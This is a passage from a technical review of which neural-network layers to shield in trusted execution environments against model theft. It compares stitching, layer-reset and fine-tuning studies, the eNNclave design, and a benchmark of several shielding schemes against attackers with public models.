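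The penalty could understate what a real attacker would lose, because Bansal and colleagues trained the stitch on the full training set, which is far more data than 500 queries would provide. It could also overstate the loss, because an attacker can fine-tune the whole joined network. Bansal and colleagues avoided doing so because, with enough data, fine-tuning can make a random front perform as well as a trained one. A more flexible stitch may also help the attacker. When *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) joined large pretrained vision models, a small non-linear stitch generally gave better results than a linear one.

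A successful stitch also doesn't prove that two layers compute the same thing. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined the front of one small ResNet to the back of another at mismatched depths. They reached high accuracy even when the front ended at a much later layer than the one where it joined the second network. They suspect that stitches find different representations that happen to produce similar results. This matters to researchers comparing features, but a thief only needs the joined network to work.

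Stitching is less informative about a defence that hides late layers, because an attacker has to retrain at least some of a public model's late layers for the victim's classes.

### Separately trained language models

Most of this evidence comes from image networks. For language models, the broadest layer-by-layer comparison is *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025). They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 openly available models from five developers, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each text at each layer, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations. They then scored each pair of layers by the average share of those ten neighbours that the two layers had in common.

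In every pair of models, layers at about the same relative depth tended to have more similar representations than layers at different depths. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model shared none with layer 10 of the same model, but six with layer 40 of the Gemma model.

Middle layers were about as similar across models as early and late ones, whereas a 2020 comparison of older language models had found more agreement in the early layers. By this measure, no part of a general-purpose language model appears especially private. Model size did affect how the middle layers matched. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B matched those of Mistral-7B almost one to one, but its many middle layers corresponded to only a few in the smaller model. If those layers perform computations that the smaller model lacks, as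 Wolfram and Schein think possible, a small public model may be a poor substitute for the middle layers of a large private one.

How closely the models agree depends on whether the comparison covers all pairs of sentences or only close neighbours. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, mainly at the next-to-last layer. They ranked pairs of sentences by their distance in each model and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, but only about 0.10 when each sentence was compared with just the nearest 0.5% of the set.

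Wolfram and Schein also looked at about the closest 0.5% of texts (ten neighbours out of 2,048), but they compared which texts were neighbours, while Wu and Khosla tested whether models put close pairs in the same order. Two models can share many neighbours and still order them differently. A private model that has to separate very similar inputs, such as two clauses in a contract, may depend on the fine distinctions on which public models disagree.

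The choice of measure can also change which layers seem most similar. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many separate features. SVCCA and a related measure gave the highest similarity in the middle layers, but the correlation between matched features was highest in some pairs of early layers and one pair of late layers.

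Stitching results for language models are more limited, and come from a few chosen joins instead of every depth. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a linear stitch between models of the same family, trained on the same data, did not recover the receiving model's full performance. *KLAS* (2026) joined the front of Llama 3.2 1B to the back of the 3B version at the layers where the next-word predictions read from each model were most alike. The resulting models answered questions slightly better than ones joined according to layer position, despite being smaller. This suggests that similarity can help an attacker choose where to join two models, at least when the measure reflects what the layers predict.

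Joining layers from two models should be easier when the victim model was fine-tuned from the public one. *Represented but misread* (2026) combined the lower layers of a base language model with the upper layers of its further-trained version, and vice versa, without a stitching layer between them. Every combination produced fluent text, but early-layer weights from one version were enough to transfer a difference in how the two versions judged authorship. An attacker who replaces missing early layers with the public model's could therefore end up with a copy that writes well but lacks some of what the private training added.

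## Resetting or retraining one layer at a time

Stitching joins layers from two networks, while a simpler experiment changes one layer of a single trained network, either by overwriting its weights or by retraining it with the rest frozen. The results give little support for choosing layers by depth alone, because the layers that matter most can be early, late or spread throughout the network.

### Original weights and new random weights

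In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang and colleagues reset a layer in two ways, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Re-initialization returns the layer's weights to the random values they had before training. Re-randomization replaces them with new random values from the same distribution.

Resetting any layer of the small digit-reading network to new random values reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, but when layers were reset to their original values, only the first was critical. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, repeated the test on 100 slightly larger networks, which averaged 96.8% accuracy before any reset. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

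| Layer reset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To its original values | −39.9 | −6.3 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −7.0 |
| To new random values | −86.9 | −86.7 | −86.6 | −87.4 | −87.0 | −86.8 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a network is large for its task, the first layer is enough and the later ones act as random projections, which mix their inputs in an arbitrary but fixed way. The surrounding layers presumably adapt to that mixing during training, which would explain why replacing it with a new random mixing ruins the network. Wider networks tolerated resets better, though the effect was weaker on the harder CIFAR-10 images.

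Whether a layer is reset to its original values or to new random ones matters for shielding. If a company trains a network from scratch, only the company has the original random values. Even if the network still performs well after a layer is reset to them, an attacker could find that layer hard to replace. If the company fine-tunes a public model, however, the original values are the public weights, and an attacker would first try using those weights in place of the shielded layer. Resetting the layer to its original values tests this attack. Re-randomizing it tests what an attacker without a public model would try first, which is to fill the layer with random values.

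The position of the critical layers also depends on the architecture. In VGG networks, as in the digit networks, the early layers were critical and the late ones robust. In ResNets, Zhang and colleagues found critical blocks throughout the network, often at the start of a stage, where the size of the data changes and the skip connection cannot pass it on unchanged. Many other blocks could even be given new random values with little harm to performance, probably because most of the signal bypassed them. More blocks became critical when the task was ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, especially in smaller ResNets.

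Reset results, like the gap closed, do not add up across layers. Layers that were individually robust to resetting were generally not robust when reset together. In some networks, the experimenters could reset about half the layers at once if they chose them carefully, but resetting all the robust ones did much more damage.

### What changes when the rest can retrain

Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets with most blocks fixed at their random starting values, so that the remaining layers could compensate. For ResNet152 on ImageNet, this gave an error rate of 35.8%, compared with 31.7% for the normal network and 41.5% when those blocks were removed before training. On CIFAR-10, removing them raised the error only from 8.5% to 9.2%. With a full training set and an easy task, a thief could do without most of these blocks.

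*Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a similar test on a trained ResNet-20. The experimenters froze the first block, reset the deeper layers and retrained them on CIFAR-10. Accuracy recovered to 91.2%, compared with the original 92.0%, but on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images it was 3 to 4% lower than before. A surrogate model could therefore score almost as well as the victim on clean test images and still perform noticeably worse in use.

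### Module criticality in fine-tuned networks

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, reset layers in a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 50,000 chest X-rays. A fine-tuned network like this is closer to a typical victim model. The first convolutional layer was critical, so its public version did not work in the fine-tuned network without further training. The final layer was also critical, unlike in networks trained from scratch. It was the only layer with no public version, because it had started from random weights.

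A reset is all or nothing. Module criticality, which Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, introduced, is a graded measure. It asks how far back towards its starting weights a layer can go, and how much random noise it can tolerate there, before the network's error exceeds a chosen limit:

$$\mu_i=\min_{\alpha,\sigma}\frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert\theta_i^{\text{final}}-\theta_i^{\text{start}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

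Here $\theta_i$ is the weights of layer $i$, $\alpha$ is the fraction of their change during training that the layer keeps, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The minimum is taken over the values of $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ that keep the error within the limit. Suppose two layers each moved a distance of 10 during training. One still works with 10% of its change and noise of 0.5, so its criticality is at most 0.01 × 100 / 0.25 = 4. The other needs 90% of its change and tolerates noise of only 0.1, which gives 0.81 × 100 / 0.01 = 8,100.

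With a refined version of this measure, Neyshabur and colleagues found that layers became more critical towards the output, which they read as agreeing with the 2014 finding that late layers are more specialized. A full reset, by contrast, had shown the first layer to be critical. For a fine-tuned victim, the graded measure is probably more useful to a defender, because it reflects how much of the private change an attacker would have to recover, and how precisely. However, it also doesn't account for retraining.

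Two other results from the same experiments suggest that a public starting model makes shielded layers easier to replace. When Neyshabur and colleagues separately fine-tuned two copies of one public network on the same data, they could average the two sets of weights without losing accuracy. They could not do this with two networks trained from scratch, even from identical random weights. An attacker who starts from the same public model as the victim is therefore more likely to relearn layers that fit the exposed ones. Public weights also sped up training even when they shuffled the images' pixels, which made the learned visual features useless.

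Which layers changed most from the public model depended on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on X-rays, CKA similarity to the public network fell from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.05 in the last stage. After fine-tuning on clip art, it was 0.33 at the first layer and 0.50 in the last stage, the highest of the five points measured. These scores are only a rough guide to private content, since two networks fine-tuned on the same X-rays scored only 0.16 against each other in the last stage.

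Which layers are critical can also depend on how a company assembles its model. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) copied some layers from a public network, started the others from scratch, fine-tuned the whole model and then reset one layer at a time. In vision transformers, the critical layers were often at the boundary between copied and new layers. In convolutional networks, they were at the end and at intervals throughout the network.

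Mason-Williams and colleagues tested seven measures for identifying critical layers from the weights alone, including a popular one based on the distribution of a weight matrix's eigenvalues. None distinguished critical layers from robust ones. Measures that also used data had some predictive value.

### Surgical fine-tuning

Resetting a layer shows what a network loses without that layer's training. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested which blocks of a network need to change for new data. They trained a network on a large dataset, then retrained one block at a time on a small amount of different data, keeping the other blocks frozen. They call this surgical fine-tuning.

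The new data differed from the original in one of three ways. Some datasets had altered inputs, such as blurred photographs. Others had the same classes but different kinds of things in them, such as other vegetables, and so needed different features. The rest changed how features related to labels. For example, CIFAR-Flip reversed the numbering of the ten classes, and in Waterbirds, water in the background was no longer a reliable sign of a waterbird. The table shows percentage accuracy on the new data.

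| New data | What differs | Best part to retrain | No retraining | Best part only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Inputs | First block | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet-C | Inputs | First block | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Living-17 | Features | Middle block | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Entity-30 | Features | Middle block | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Labels | Last layer | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
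| Waterbirds | Labels | Last layer | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | Labels | Last layer | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

A two-layer network considered by Lee and colleagues shows why the first layer can be the right one to change. The network is $f(x)=v^\top\phi(Bx)$, where $B$ is the first layer, $v$ is the last and $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose a new sensor turns each input $x$ into $Ax$, where $A$ is reversible. Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the change exactly, because $BA^{-1}Ax=Bx$. Changing only $v$ may not help. For example, if the sensor reverses every sign and $Bx$ was always positive, $\phi$ now outputs only zeros and no choice of $v$ can recover the information. If the inputs stay the same but the correct outputs are all $t$ times as large, replacing $v$ with $tv$ is enough.

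Retraining one block beat retraining every layer by 0.4 to 7.9 points, and the advantage was often small. Most of the new datasets had between 400 and 5,000 images. On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage shrank as the number of images grew, so a company with more data might reasonably retrain every layer.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to an attack. Lee and colleagues damaged one part of a CIFAR-10 network by adding noise to its weights, then retrained different parts on images from the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set. Retraining only the damaged part restored accuracy to about 92%, whether that part was early, middle or late in the network. When the first block was damaged, retraining only the last layer gave 34% accuracy, but when the last layer was damaged, retraining only the third block fully made up for it.

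This suggests that hiding any single block is weak protection against an attacker with thousands of labels. But noisy weights may retain traces of the originals, which an attacker could not get from a shielded layer, and 10,000 labels is 20 times the 500 or so that evaluations usually give an attacker.

Lee and colleagues also tried to predict which layers to retrain by dividing the size of each layer's gradient (the direction and strength of the change training would make to its weights) by the size of its weights. This score was highest for the damaged block. On the seven datasets, setting each layer's learning rate by the score matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning but usually did worse than retraining only the best block. The score takes little compute, so a defender could use it as a first estimate of where private data will change a public model.

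### Whether the pattern holds in newer models

Mason-Williams and colleagues report that the 2022 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper found critical and robust layers in vision transformers too. In their own experiments, Mason-Williams and colleagues put new random weights into single layers of networks trained on ImageNet. Accuracy often collapsed in a ResNet34, but many layers of a vision transformer could be randomized with little loss of accuracy. Hiding only one of those layers would achieve almost nothing, even against an attacker with no public model, because the attacker could fill it with random weights.

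Lee and colleagues tested surgical fine-tuning on CLIP, a vision transformer pretrained on images with captions. On tissue images from a new hospital, where equipment and processing differed, retraining only the embedding layer (the first) gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for all layers and 87.5% for the last three blocks. On satellite images from Africa, where buildings look different, retraining only the last three blocks gave the best accuracy, 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers and 36.0% for the embedding layer.

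These differences depended partly on the training algorithm. With AdamW, which works better for transformers, the hospital model reached 96.2% before it had seen the new hospital's images, and retraining different sets of layers gave results between 95.0% and 96.9%. For the satellite images, retraining the last three blocks was still clearly best in the smaller of two models, but retraining all layers was slightly better in the larger one.

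*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent support from five robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers fine-tuned one component at a time and measured how far its weights moved. Changes in the appearance of a scene mainly affected the vision component, and changes in the wording of instructions mainly affected the language component. New objects affected both the vision component and the one that produces movements. This held for all five models, which ranged from 93 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers caution that how far the weights move is only a proxy for a component's need to adapt.

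The choice of layers may matter much less when no clear difference in the data favors particular layers. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) describes trying to correct an image classifier's remaining errors by retraining three of its seven groups of layers. One selection appeared to fix 22 of about 450 errors, but fixed only 9 when the experimenters repeated the test under a standard procedure. They then tried all 35 possible selections, which differed from the original by only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and concluded that their method of choosing layers had failed. A company that compares only two or three shielding choices could easily mistake such variation for a real difference.

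A public transformer's late layers are also less useful on unusual data. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) tested frozen vision transformers by training a simple classifier on the output of each layer. The more the new images differed from the pretraining data, the worse the final layers did, while the middle layers were less affected. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found the same, and also found that after fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer. An attacker with unusual images would therefore gain less from a public model's last layers than from those of the victim's model. But this does not show that the private change is in the late weights, since better early layers would also improve the output of every later layer.

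### Two hypothetical cameras

Suppose two companies start from the same public image network. An orchard company fine-tunes it on ordinary colour photographs to recognize plant diseases that its own experts have labelled. A security company wants to recognize people, dogs and cars, which the public network already does, but its camera records heat instead of visible light, so it retrains only the first block.

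An attacker with 500 labels might then get the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Layers shielded | Orchard: surrogate accuracy | Orchard: gap closed | Security: surrogate accuracy | Security: gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| First block | 86% | 5% | 60% | 100% |
| Last block | 55% | 82.5% | 88% | 0% |
| All | 48% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

Replacing the first block's weights with random numbers would ruin both models, so this test cannot distinguish them. Restoring the block's public weights would do little harm to the orchard model and a lot to the security model. The orchard company should hide its late layers, following the usual rule. If the security company did the same, it would shield weights that anyone can download and expose the only ones it had trained.

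Hiding the first block protects the security company's model as well as hiding everything, but the model is still not safe. Lee and colleagues found that retraining the first block helped on corrupted photographs with as little as one labelled image per class. The attacker owns the camera and can collect heat images and the model's outputs for them, so they may be able to relearn a simple change in the input quickly. With more queries, the 60% could rise well towards 88%.

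The result would also differ if the security company had retrained every layer. The late layers would then contain some of what the network learned from heat images, and hiding only the first block would close less of the gap. A company that can shield only a few layers may therefore do better to choose those layers before training and freeze the rest at their public values.

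## eNNclave: a frozen public network with a private final classifier

The simplest way to choose layers before training is to freeze a public network and train only a new classifier on top of it. *eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) shields models this way. It runs the public layers, or feature extractor, outside the TEE and the private classifier in an enclave, the protected region that Intel's SGX provides.

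eNNclave was designed with two uses in mind. In one, a company installs face recognition on its laptops and worries that someone who steals a laptop could extract employees' faces from the model. In the other, a firm sells a spam filter but wants to keep the model secret, and its customers want to keep their email private. In both cases, the model has to run on the user's machine without revealing its weights.

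Schlögl and Böhme take their split directly from transfer learning, treating the early layers as general and the final layers as specific to the task. The final layers are often dense, meaning every output depends on every input.

### Why the extractor has to be frozen

Retraining a whole network lets the private data affect every layer, including the exposed ones. A frozen extractor keeps the weights from the public file, so they can't contain anything about data the company used later.

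This guarantee holds even if the early layers are not general. An extractor poorly suited to the task would reveal just as little, but the classifier built on it would be less accurate. Before release, a company can measure accuracy much more easily than leakage.

The design should automatically score 100% on gap closed, because copying the exposed layers gives an attacker nothing beyond the public model. However, the attacker does learn that the extractor is unmodified and only the classifier is missing, which shielding the whole model could conceal.

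The freeze has to be complete. Many newer networks contain batch normalization layers, which store running averages of the data passing through them, and some software keeps updating these averages during training even when the weights are fixed. The VGG networks in eNNclave have no such layers.

A company could also gain some accuracy by retraining more layers than it shields. Schlögl and Böhme mentioned this option but had no precise way to measure how much the retrained, exposed layers would reveal.

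### The cost of moving the cut

eNNclave can cut a network between any two layers. The client's machine runs the public part normally and passes the resulting features to the enclave, which returns only a class label. To fit into SGX's limited memory, the enclave loads and decrypts the private weights one layer at a time.

All the private layers run together inside the enclave, and no data leaves it between layers. Schlögl and Böhme consider an earlier system, which enclosed each layer separately, vulnerable to attacks on individual layers. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also warn that an attacker who can see everything entering and leaving a shielded layer may be able to reconstruct its weights.

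Schlögl and Böhme timed every possible cut in VGG-16. The table shows the average time to classify one image.

| Layers in the enclave | What they include | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0.07 |
| 1 | The last dense layer | 0.86 |
| 5 | All three dense layers | 1.31 |
| 8 | Also the last convolutional layer | 4.96 |
| 12 | Also three more convolutional layers | 27.0 |
| 24 | The whole network | 125.3 |

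The eNNclave paper recommends the cut at five layers, two of which are active only during training. With this cut, classifying an image takes 1.31 seconds, about 17 times as long as with no enclave. More than half of that time is spent starting the enclave. If the enclave is already running, an image takes about 0.53 seconds.

The dense layers hold about a quarter of the network's weights but account for less than 1% of the computing time when the whole network runs in the enclave. For this type of network, shielding the layers that are private under transfer learning therefore takes little computing time. The time measured for the whole network probably overstates the slowdown a TEE causes, since the enclave's convolution code was less optimized than TensorFlow's.

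Splitting saved much less time for a small text network. The network took 1.16 seconds to run with the recommended split and 1.35 seconds with every layer shielded, compared with 0.02 seconds without an enclave. A company with a model this small might as well shield all of it.

### What freezing did to accuracy

To measure any loss from freezing the extractor, Schlögl and Böhme retrained each network twice on the same data, once with all layers free to change and once with the extractor frozen. The image task, MIT67, was to recognize 67 kinds of indoor scene from 5,360 training images. One VGG-16 had been pretrained on ImageNet and another on Places365, a large set of indoor and outdoor scene photographs. The text network had learned to predict star ratings from book reviews, and its new task was to do the same for 800 reviews of CDs and vinyl records.

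| Pretraining data | New task | All layers free | Extractor frozen | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Indoor scenes | 59.7% | 57.1% | 2.6 |
| Places365 | Indoor scenes | 62.9% | 60.1% | 2.8 |
| Book reviews | Music reviews | 48.5% | 47.0% | 1.5 |

The frozen Places365 network did about as well as the ImageNet network with every layer trainable, so choosing a public model closer to the task made up for the performance lost by freezing.

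These tests are small. The text result uses only 200 test reviews, so a difference of 1.5 points is three reviews. Schlögl and Böhme also did not tune their training settings to match published results, and better tuning might have helped the unfrozen networks more than the frozen ones. Still, the losses are small enough that many companies would accept them in return for the guarantee.

### Why another test found a 34% loss

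Zhang and colleagues tried the same design on their own models and datasets and reported an average accuracy loss of 34%, so they left eNNclave out of their security tests.

Zhang and colleagues report the figure inconsistently. They describe the loss as about ten times that of their own system, TEESlice, a later design that also keeps the backbone public. But they give TEESlice's loss as 0.34%, so 34% would be a hundred times as much. A loss of 3.4% would fit the comparison and would be close to Schlögl and Böhme's results, which come to between 3% and 4.5% as a share of the original accuracy. The comparison is more likely to be the mistake, though, because Zhang and colleagues say the design reduces accuracy significantly, and Li and colleagues still list accuracy as its limitation in the extended version of the paper.

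If 34% is right, several differences between the experiments could explain it. Zhang and colleagues report only the average, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributed.

- **The size of the private part.** Zhang and colleagues made only the last layer private. Schlögl and Böhme trained three dense layers with about 5 million weights, which can combine the public features in more complicated ways.
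- **The images.** Schlögl and Böhme resized their photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, the size VGG-16 expects. Two of Zhang and colleagues' four datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, consist of images of 32 by 32 pixels. Features learned from large photographs may work poorly on such small ones.
- **The task.** Another of their datasets, UTKFace, required the network to classify faces by race, which is further from ImageNet's object classes than indoor scenes are.
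- **The amount of private data.** The CIFAR datasets have 50,000 training images each, so a network with every layer free has much more to learn from than one trained on 5,360. This agrees with Gerace and colleagues' finding that the best number of layers to keep falls as the training set grows.

Results from language models suggest that a loss of this size is plausible. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) built text classifiers from BERT and a single new layer. When judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, the classifier with the larger version of BERT reached 91% accuracy if all of BERT was trained and 75% if BERT was frozen. On the harder task of judging how two sentences relate, accuracy fell from 83% to 43%, where guessing would give 33%. The new layer was trained for only three passes through the data at a low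 learning rate, so longer training might have narrowed both gaps.

The accuracy lost by freezing therefore depends heavily on the task. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) also found that fine-tuning image networks usually beat training a classifier on fixed features, but the difference was small on some datasets.

The loss also depends on the public model, and public models have improved greatly. With *DINOv3* (2025), a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, a single linear layer on frozen features scored 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100. The best of Zhang and colleagues' fully trained victim models scored about 95% and 80%. An extractor that large won't run on most phones, but the result shows that freezing does not inherently cause the 34% loss.

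### Learning the classifier from its answers

The other objection is that an attacker may not need to see the private weights. Anyone can compute the public features for an input, so each query to the device shows how the private classifier responds to a known set of features. If the classifier is small, an attacker may not need many answers to reproduce it.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested this on their text classifiers. When BERT was frozen, they needed between 513 and 1,536 queries to make copies that agreed with the original on every test input. The queries could be ordinary sentences that a real user might submit, which would make the theft hard to detect.

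The usual cap on queries, about 1% of the victim's training set, would not have prevented this copying. It would have allowed about 670 queries on one task and 3,900 on the other, enough to copy three of the four frozen models perfectly.

Copying worked less well when BERT had been fine-tuned along with the classifier, because the attacker could only approximate the features. Agreement fell to about 80% on the first task and 44% on the second, despite more queries. This is a reason to fine-tune BERT rather than freeze it only if the fine-tuned layers are hidden. A company that fine-tuned BERT and then exposed everything except the last layer would again give the attacker the exact features, along with whatever the exposed layers had learned from private data.

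eNNclave may be harder to copy than these classifiers for two reasons. It returns only a label, whereas Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' models returned a probability for every class. They expect that limiting this information would make copying harder, but did not test it. eNNclave's classifier also has three dense layers, while their result covers only one.

Neither difference rules out slower copying. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), attackers fine-tuned the public BERT on a victim model's answers and obtained accurate copies, generally with as many queries as the victim had training examples. The problem also affects commercial models. *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024) reports recovering the whole final layer of two OpenAI models through ordinary access for less than $20.

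A model's outputs can also reveal its training data. Schlögl and Böhme cite a membership inference attack that was 92% accurate with fuller outputs and still 66% accurate when given only labels. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

eNNclave aims only to stop a client from learning the private weights faster than repeated queries would allow, so its security claim doesn't cover attacks that use only queries. But eNNclave works offline, and the client can query it as often as they like.

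### When the design is sound

eNNclave suits tasks for which public features are already good enough. A company can check this by training the classifier on frozen features and comparing its accuracy with that of a fully fine-tuned network. It should try several public models, since the Places365 result shows how much the choice can matter.

The orchard company from the earlier example might well pass this test, because its photographs resemble those the public network was trained on. The security company probably would not, because its heat camera produces a different kind of image.

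The company also needs a way to limit queries on a device it doesn't control. Schlögl and Böhme note that an enclave could count queries using known techniques, but they did not build this. An enclave loses its memory when it restarts, so the count must be saved elsewhere, and the system must prevent the device's owner from restoring an older count.

The query limit needed depends on the classifier. For MIT67, 1% of the training set is about 53 queries, fewer than one for each of the 67 classes. An attacker would probably learn little from them. A spam filter has only two classes and may need to process thousands of emails a day, so a limit strict enough to prevent copying could make the filter useless.

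These two conditions can conflict. The better the public features suit a task, the fewer examples the company or an attacker is likely to need to train a new classifier. If a few hundred labels are enough to train a good one, hiding the company's version protects little. The design is most useful when the features are good but the classifier still needs many expensive labels, as when there are many similar classes that only experts can tell apart.

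## Five shielding schemes tested against an attacker with a public model

eNNclave fixes the private layers before training starts. Most other designs begin with a network that a company has already fine-tuned in full, then choose which parts to hide. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested five such designs against an attacker who can download the public starting model. None came close to the protection of whole-model shielding, and hiding the last layer did not clearly beat hiding the first four.

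### Two schemes designed against other attacks

DarkneTZ runs a network's first layers in the device's ordinary operating system and passes their output to TrustZone, which runs the rest. The protected layers stay encrypted in storage, and only TrustZone holds the key. Mo and colleagues built it on a development board comparable to a phone, with 16 MB of protected memory, enough for the last layer of a large image network or several layers of a small one.

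Mo and colleagues aimed to prevent membership inference. They gave their attack everything the device's owner could read, including the activations of every exposed layer, and trained it to tell training images from new ones. Against an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, its precision (the share of images it labelled as training images that really were) was 85%. Hiding the last layer reduced this to 51%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Hiding layers at the input end made little difference. They did not test an attacker who rebuilds the missing layer.

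*Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) hides users' pictures from a cloud provider, for example when a homeowner's security cameras send video away for analysis. An enclave runs the first layers and releases their output only once nobody could recognize the scene in it. Convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through them, so the test for release is the size of the output. Ten volunteers identified every object when the output was larger than 110 by 110 pixels, but their accuracy dropped sharply between 12 and 18 pixels, so Elgamal and Nahrstedt set the threshold at 20 by 20.

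In the Serdab paper's example network, GoogLeNet, the input picture was hard to recognize after four layers, so Zhang and colleagues tested Serdab with the first four layers shielded. Their test simplifies Serdab's design, because the safe depth varies by network and the fastest version spreads the layers over two enclaves and a GPU. Serdab was never meant to hide weights, so its benchmark results are evidence only about shielding early layers.

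### The benchmark

Zhang and colleagues configured DarkneTZ to shield only the last layer. The other three schemes do not choose layers by depth:

- **Magnitude** shields the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, along with the network's non-linear steps.
- **SOTER** shields a random 20% of the layers and multiplies the weights of the others by a number that disguises their values.
- **ShadowNet** shields the non-linear steps and disguises the convolutional weights by adding random masks and shuffling their order.

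The main tests used the convolutional networks AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned public versions of each on four datasets, which gave 12 victim models. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and UTKFace. STL10 has photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and UTKFace has faces, which they sorted into four classes.

The attacker filled in the shielded parts of each model with public weights and retrained the result as described earlier. The attacker saw only the labels the original model returned, and the number of queries was less than 1% of the size of the training set. ShadowNet disguises the weights it leaves exposed, so the attacker had to recover those first.

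The table gives averages over the 12 cases. The first and last columns of numbers are the paper's ratios to whole-model shielding, and the middle column is the gap closed, calculated from the accuracy in each case.

| Scheme | Model stealing, relative accuracy | Model stealing, gap closed | Membership inference, relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shielding | 4.28 | 0% | 1.39 |
| DarkneTZ (last layer) | 3.92 | 10% | 1.28 |
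| Serdab (first four layers) | 4.03 | 10% | 1.34 |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 15% | 1.25 |
| SOTER | 3.76 | 21% | 1.16 |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 11% | 1.39 |
| Whole model | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

ShadowNet's ratio of 4.28 for model stealing does not match the average of its 12 results, which is about 4.0, but by either figure it protected very little. SOTER did best, but it hides a fifth of the layers and so adds more overhead than DarkneTZ.

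### Late against early

In the case of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the surrogate scored 81.63% with nothing shielded and 15.41% with everything shielded. It scored 70.11% when only the last layer was hidden and 78.01% when only the first four were:

$$\text{late: }\frac{81.63-70.11}{81.63-15.41}\approx 17\%\qquad\text{early: }\frac{81.63-78.01}{81.63-15.41}\approx 5\%$$

Shielding the late layers was three times as effective here, as the transfer-learning rule predicts, but the attacker still recovered most of the model's accuracy.

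For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the order reverses, with the first four layers giving more protection than the last one. The surrogate scored 83.72% with no shielding, 77.15% with the last layer hidden, 63.58% with the first four hidden and 24.38% with everything hidden. Hiding the last layer closed 11% of the gap between no shielding and full shielding, and hiding the first four closed 34%.

The next table shows the gap closed in all 12 cases, with late shielding first and early shielding second.

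| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11% / 34% | 33% / 22% | 2% / 12% | 3% / 17% |
| ResNet18 | 11% / 3% | 17% / 5% | 2% / 4% | 11% / 14% |
| VGG16 | 7% / 2% | 15% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 8% / 4% |

Late shielding gave the lower surrogate accuracy in 7 of the 12 cases, about what chance would produce. In one of those 7, VGG16 on STL10, the difference was 0.16 percentage points. The average gap closed is the same for both schemes.

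The results seem to depend on the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, late shielding won with every network and closed an average of 22% of the gap, compared with 6% on the other datasets. A limit of 500 queries allows only five labels for each of CIFAR-100's classes, but 50 for each of CIFAR-10's. With 50 examples per class, an attacker can relearn a final layer quite well if the layers below it already produce good features.

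Early shielding's average comes mostly from AlexNet. Without AlexNet, early shielding closed only 4% of the gap, compared with 9% for late shielding. AlexNet has eight layers, so hiding four hides half the network. The attacker must also join public and private layers near the middle, where Yosinski and colleagues found that cutting AlexNet did the most damage. In the deeper networks, the first four layers make up a much smaller share of the network, and public replacements worked almost as well as the victim's own layers. With VGG16, the attacker lost less than 2 points of accuracy on every dataset.

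Li and colleagues later added two more networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, for a total of 20 cases. Across all 20, surrogate accuracy averaged 4.27 times the whole-model baseline with late shielding and 4.10 times with early shielding, reversing the earlier order. Late shielding gave the lower accuracy in 9 of the 20 cases, including all five on CIFAR-100.

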